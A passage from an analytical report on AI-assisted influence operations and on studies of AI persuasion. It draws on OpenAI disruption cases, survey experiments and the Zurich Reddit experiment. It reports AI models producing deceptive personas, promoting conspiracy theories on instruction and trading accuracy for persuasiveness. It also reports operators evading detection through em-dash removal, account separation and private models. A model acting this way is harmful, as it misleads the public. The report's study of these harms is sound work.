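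The operators behind the August case created a more elaborate "International Burke Institute", which claimed to be based in Israel and listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. It published a "sovereignty index" favorable to Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. One, on migration, carried the name of an Australian professor of food science.

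These operators used ChatGPT for promotional posts, yet they still plagiarised, as the Russian agents behind Alice Donovan had done years earlier. OpenAI thinks they wanted genuine scholarship to make the site look legitimate. If so, they needed a reputation, which a text generator couldn't supply. OpenAI also found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute, but it couldn't establish how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

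Operators have placed articles in existing news outlets, which already have readers and some credibility. A Chinese operation placed Spanish-language articles critical of the United States on Latin American news sites, sometimes as sponsored content, according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025). In the No Bell operation, many of the articles carried the name of "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly held a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found his byline on 53 articles but no trace of him in Norwegian research records. His photograph also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

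The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", invented at least seven journalists. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and then to draft pitches to editors. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that one of the outlets that published the articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. However, the articles themselves often drew few comments or reactions.

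The total of almost 100 published articles combines very different kinds of publication. Middle East Monitor, a British site, ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to NBC News figures that NPR cited. Another invented author posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts beforehand. The total therefore doesn't show how many editors the operation fooled.

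Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write English good enough for legitimate outlets. If he is right, the LLM also helped with distribution, because better English helped get the articles past editors.

### The Russian research centre

Operation "Dark Clark", the other case in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, reached further than any operation the company had reported before. Its operators appear to have controlled the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They acted through an invented leader named Mia Clark. The centre hired people in the region, who apparently did honest research without knowing they worked for Russians. Their work made up most of the centre's publications.

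The operators also forged material, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation. One fake recording had Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, another had an employee of the state water company claim that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it.

The 5 came from a trick in Peru. According to the operators' reports, they posed by email as Lima's regional education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, and the story reached the Polish press. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring entry to people who said they supported Bandera.

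News reports confirm the event and the reaction. The operators claim that the fake email caused the event, but OpenAI warned that they also took credit for things they had nothing to do with. The trick hardly needed an LLM, since anyone with decent Spanish could have written the email and the rest depended on the press and a politician. OpenAI wrote that both October operations closely resembled complex operations from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier.

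### Reports, translation and code

The Russian users in Dark Clark mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unidentified superior. The reports discussed pay, hiring and firing at the research centre, which led OpenAI to conclude that the users probably ran it. Linvill thought they were underlings who wanted to do less work, and that using ChatGPT to do so helped get them caught.

Other operators used the model to manage workers in different places. In Trolling Stone, a Russian speaker asked ChatGPT to translate instructions, apparently for someone in Pakistan, on how many posts to publish and how to make fake accounts convincing. The user in Pakistan asked for help following another set of instructions, which required each fake account to post 20 times a day. In both Trolling Stone and No Bell, users tried to keep em-dashes out of their texts because readers associate them with AI. A Ghanaian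 site published one article with its em-dashes missing and its sentences garbled.

The Chinese users who attacked data centres asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. They also had ChatGPT edit a report on Facebook strategy. The report recommended building personas around lifestyle and professional posts, keeping backup accounts, and separating the accounts' activity so that Facebook wouldn't detect coordination. Such planning would defeat simple methods of detecting coordination, but the campaign still reached almost nobody.

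Counts of AI-written posts don't include any of this work. Using language models for it may save an operation more than using them to write posts, since it also reduces the cost of managing staff and accounts, but nobody has published figures on the savings.

### When the model refuses

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who has since become prime minister. The plan included negative comments about her, complaints from fake foreign residents, and anger over American tariffs. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

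The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI found one of the unusual hashtags named in the report on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, alongside memes attacking Takaichi. The campaign had little effect. No video that OpenAI found on YouTube had more than four views, and the most-seen meme on Pixiv had 108. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, so OpenAI probably saw only part of the campaign.

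The user called this work "cyber special operations". The reports that ChatGPT edited described 300 operators in one province and similar teams in others, with thousands of fake accounts on more than 300 foreign platforms. One unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments. Operators have an incentive to exaggerate their success to their superiors, so such a low figure is fairly credible.

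Many of the tactics could work without an audience. The teams filed false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended, created impostor accounts in their names, and posted a fake obituary of one of them. According to the user, operators also posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident that public statements had broken the law. Some targets reportedly posted less or stopped entirely. OpenAI couldn't verify all of this, but it found impostor accounts like those the user described, and Voice of America had reported the false obituary in 2023. The Breakout Scale can't capture such harm, because a message can frighten one person into silence without anyone else seeing it.

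Banning accounts has similar limits. OpenAI exposed a Russian operation called "Stop News" in October 2024 and was banning its accounts again a year later. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) links the operation to a marketing company that had also used other companies' AI tools to make videos for YouTube. A ban also can't stop an operator from using a model on its own computers. The Chinese user's reports described teams systematically using models they ran themselves, and named DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, although *Propaganda Forensics* had independently traced another campaign's texts to an open-weight model.

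Not everyone with access to private models uses them. The Chinese operators who attacked American AI in 2026 used ChatGPT to do it, and OpenAI couldn't tell why. But OpenAI's reports cover only operators who chose a service that could monitor them. Similarly, fox8 was discovered only because its owner failed to filter out refusals. A more careful operation could have a much larger audience, or none, without being included in the count of 30. The Chinese teams' use of private models became known only because one person also asked ChatGPT to edit the paperwork.

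## What the content does to its readers

An operation's effect depends on how much content it produces, how many people see it, how many of them believe it, and how many act on it, for instance by sharing it or voting differently. A high figure for one of these doesn't imply a high figure for the next. A site can publish thousands of articles that nobody reads, and a reader can accept a claim about Syria without acting on it. Most studies measure one or two of these four quantities.

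### A propaganda site before and after AI

In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub revealed that DCWeekly, a site that looked like an American news outlet, belonged to a Russian influence operation. The operation used it to pass off invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, as journalism. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated it. Most of the site's other articles were probably there to make it look genuine.

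At first the operators copied those articles almost word for word, mainly from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 20 September 2023 they began using GPT-3 to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. They sometimes published the model's notes by mistake, including a statement that an article "favors Republicans and Trump" as instructed.

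In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) used the switch as a natural experiment. They collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and found that daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. They based the earlier level on the site's busier months, because output had dropped shortly before the switch and comparing against that lull would have exaggerated the gain. They couldn't rule out that the operators had changed other things at the same time.

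The range of topics also seems to have widened. The researchers estimated how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated the article's entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is topic *i*'s share of the article. An article on a single topic has an entropy of 0, and entropy rises as the article divides more evenly among topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This increase is weaker evidence of broader coverage across the site than it looks, because entropy measures how mixed each article is. A site with 28 articles on 28 different topics could still score 0. The site's wider choice of sources is better evidence, as is the large increase in content about guns and crime that a separate classifier detected after the switch, even when the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

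In a survey of 880 American adults, the researchers tested ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Both sets of articles raised agreement with their main claims. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily have been chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. With only 20 articles, the test could have missed a modest difference. But the older articles were mostly copied from established partisan outlets, so coming close was a fairly good result for GPT-3. The study measured production and belief, but not how many people visited the site.

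### Propaganda in a survey experiment

The reader test largely followed the method Goldstein, Chao and colleagues used in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults about six claims from real Russian or Iranian propaganda, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. GPT-3 wrote three articles on each claim, prompted with a sentence or two from the original article and three unrelated propaganda articles as models of style. Each respondent read articles on two of the claims and gave an opinion on the other four without reading anything. Those opinions served as the control.

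| What respondents read on the topic | Share who agreed with the main claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, prompt edited by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, edited prompt, best of three articles | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles therefore raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, against 23 for the originals. With a little human help, either removing two of the 18 articles or editing the prompts, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The last row overstates what a propagandist could expect, because "best" means the article that respondents agreed with most, and a propagandist would have to guess in advance which one that was.

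The effects are large partly because of the conditions of the experiment. Respondents had agreed to read the articles, many probably had no firm opinion on the topics, and they answered right after reading, about the most favourable moment for the propagandist.

### Newer models and conversations

GPT-3 is now an old model. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 LLMs on 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, the study's nearest equivalent to a propaganda article. The reported differences imply that these messages moved opinion by about 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The 19.1 points in the earlier experiment refer to the share of people who agreed, so the lower figure here doesn't mean that models became less persuasive after GPT-3.

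Most participants had a conversation with a model instead of reading a written message. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than the message, and those with GPT-4.5 were 52% more persuasive. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

Tailoring messages with personal information about the participant, a risk Augenstein and colleagues had warned about in 2023, added only about 0.4 points in these experiments. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked much better but made the models less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They also made a small open-weight Llama model more persuasive by generating at least 12 possible replies at each turn and using a second model to pick the most promising. Its effect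 rose from about 6 points to 9, matching an older version of GPT-4o. An operator who uses a private model may therefore lose little persuasive power.

Those conversations covered ordinary policy questions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested mostly false content in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. The researchers allowed the models to lie in every experiment except the one that required accuracy.

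| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

(Changes are in points on a scale from 0 to 100.)

True claims were not consistently better than false ones at changing average beliefs. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made little difference, but an instruction to be accurate made it roughly two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracies. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote them or argued against them, and belief in them fell by 14 points even when the model was instructed to increase it. This shows that a company can build a model that resists such misuse, but people can still run open-weight models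 without those safeguards.

Corrections worked well. In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the model's falsehoods left participants about 6 points less convinced than they had been at the start. But participants received the correction immediately, which rarely happens to people who read a false post.

The fourth experiment came closest to measuring action. Participants wrote mock social media posts and rated how likely they would be to share them. After a model argued against a conspiracy theory, the proportion willing to post in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. When a model argued for a theory, participants came to believe it more, but the proportion willing to post in support of it rose by at most 9 points, and the rise was not statistically significant for any model.

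The chatbot results could overstate or understate the effect of fake profiles, because a conversation with a chatbot is very different from a covert post in a feed. Participants were paid and knew they were talking to an AI. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, they stayed for nine minutes on average, and the model could answer each doubt. A post gets a few seconds from someone who didn't ask for it, but it can seem to come from a neighbour or a fellow patient, and a dozen other accounts can appear to agree with it.

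When the content is a plain argument, it may matter little who readers think wrote it. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 people, in which a misleading AI-written article swayed readers regardless of whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. The experiments didn't test invented life stories, which depend on readers believing that somebody lived them.

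### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested invented life stories on people who hadn't agreed to take part. They chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta".

The team described its method in an unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Between November 2024 and March 2025, its accounts commented on 1,061 posts. For each post, models drafted 16 replies, another model chose one through a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the text for harmful content. Some replies were based only on the post. Others also used the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had inferred from their Reddit history. A third group came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had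 earned deltas.

The personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, the generic replies 17% and the fine-tuned model's replies 9%, compared with 3% for human commenters. According to the draft, no user suggested that an AI had written the comments.

The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum's rules banned AI-generated comments, and the researchers had not asked the moderators or the users for permission. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

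The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, calling the risks minimal. The researchers then decided not to publish, according to a university statement in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). Reddit's top lawyer told users the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

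Its results would carry limited weight even if the researchers had obtained consent. They randomly assigned posts among the three AI versions, but not between AI and human commenters. The 3% human figure averages everyone who chose to reply, including people who wrote a quick line, while the AI entered the best of 16 attempts. The team also dropped more than half the posts because someone had later deleted them, which would inflate the success rate if unpersuaded posters deleted more often. The Decoder reported 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or under 8%, but that rate is per comment, not per post.

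The forum's users had also asked for counterarguments, and a delta may mean only that a user acknowledged a good point. Nobody checked whether opinions had changed a month later, or how much the false biographies contributed. The finding that personalised and generic replies performed almost equally well is more trustworthy, since posts were assigned at random to one or the other, and it agrees with the small effect of personalisation in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

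### Multiplying views by effect

None of these studies measured both the audience and the persuasive effect of a real covert post. A rough calculation can combine the two:

people persuaded = people who read the post × share of readers it persuades

Two tweets from the Fish Food operation had 57 and just over 150,000 views. If every view were a new reader and the tweets worked as well as GPT-3's articles did in Goldstein and colleagues' experiment, then:

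57 × 0.191 ≈ 11 people

150,000 × 0.191 ≈ 28,650 people

Both products are best treated as upper bounds. A view is counted when a post appears on a screen, and one person may account for several views, whereas respondents in the experiment had agreed to read a whole article. Many followers of a political account already agree with it, which leaves fewer people to persuade. The effect also fades. If a quarter of the views came from separate people who read the tweet (an invented figure), and about 40% of the effect lasted a month, as it did for GPT-4o's conversations, the 28,650 would fall to about 2,900, and only some of those people would do anything differently.

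The calculation also shows why better writing helps a small account so little. Doubling the persuasiveness of the tweet with 57 views would win over at most 11 more people. But the bounds apply only to single tweets, not to claims that many accounts spread or a newspaper reports.

### The case that supply matters little

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued that demand and attention limit misinformation far more than supply does. False stories were already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user saw very few of them. A small, very active group, typically strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, saw most of them. If these people already find all the misinformation they want and others aren't looking for it, producing more of it changes little. Their evidence came mostly from wealthy democracies, and they acknowledged that AI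 might do more harm elsewhere.

Their argument fits the case of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that targeted the 2016 US election. It had 400 people producing content and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. In 2023, Gregory Eady and colleagues studied the agency's Twitter campaign in *Nature Communications*, combining survey answers with data on what the same people could have seen in their feeds. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and strong Republicans saw far more than others. The researchers detected no effect on opinions or voting.

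Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, extended the case to elections. They cited a trial in which about 1.7 million persuadable voters received an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. They also doubted that more realistic fakes would be much more persuasive, because people judge a video largely by who shares it and trust a poor phone recording from the BBC more than a polished clip from a stranger.

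One of the sceptics' supporting points now looks weaker. *Don't Panic (Yet)* suggested that LLMs may on average persuade better when the evidence is on their side, but Costello and colleagues have since found no such advantage when they measured average beliefs. Their result on sharing, however, favours the sceptics.

### Effects that averages can miss

Critics can accept all this about individual false posts and still worry about other effects, such as the fake consensus that Schroeder and colleagues fear AI swarms could create. This effect doesn't depend on people seeking out misinformation, because someone reading the replies under a genuine news story may see the fake accounts there.

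Repetition could also make the content more persuasive. People are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect, and *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* raises the possibility that AI could exploit this effect across many accounts. Simon and Altay reply that the effect disappears when people distrust the source. This reply is not decisive, because operators build personas so that people will trust them.

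Operators may also target small groups. Suppose a campaign targets 10,000 voters in an electorate of a million and changes the votes of 5% of them. Those 500 votes could decide a very close election, but they move the overall result by only 0.05 percentage points, which an ordinary national survey couldn't detect. A finding of no average effect is therefore much stronger evidence against mass persuasion than against the persuasion of small groups.

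Fakes can also do harm without being believed, by reducing trust in genuine content. If people expect fabrications, they may dismiss real recordings, and politicians can encourage them to. Sceptics answer that politicians did this before generative AI. Yet Simon and Altay also cite an analysis of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, which found that they were good at spotting false news but too doubtful of true news. That makes excessive distrust at least as serious a concern as gullibility. After the Reddit experiment, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether the forum's members would still trust that they were arguing with people.

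Effects that build up over years are the hardest to assess. The eight-month trial of political advertising is the best evidence against them, but a fake persona that a reader has known for years may influence that reader differently.

### Evidence from elections

The 2024 elections did not bear out the most alarming predictions. Calvet-Bademunt, writing for the think tank the Future of Free Speech, reports that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found no significant evidence that AI had changed results in the elections it studied, including those in Britain and France. This is good evidence against large effects, but it doesn't rule out a few hundred changed votes or a gradual loss of trust.

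In one real attempt to influence an election, up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The calls were meant to change voters' behaviour directly, without changing their political opinions. Jackson and Harper's *Promise and Peril* (2025) also lists Russian attempts at interference and an AI-driven campaign to manipulate Americans who supported Ukraine.

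Linzer and Harper (2025) warned in *Countdown to the Midterms* against treating the absence of a catastrophe in 2024 as a sign of stability. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment, takes a similar position. It finds that AI-written content can match human writing in experiments, and that real-world use for manipulation is documented but not widespread.

Hackenburg and colleagues doubted that people would hold long political conversations with an AI outside a paid study. Since then, chatbots have gained an audience that comes by choice. Hendrix (2026) notes in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that by the midterm campaign, millions of people were using them to find information about elections, though looking up a voting rule is not the same as debating policy for nine minutes. A foreign operator doesn't control what those chatbots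 say, so to reach their users it would have to get false text into the material the chatbots learn from or search, as the Pravda network apparently tries to do.
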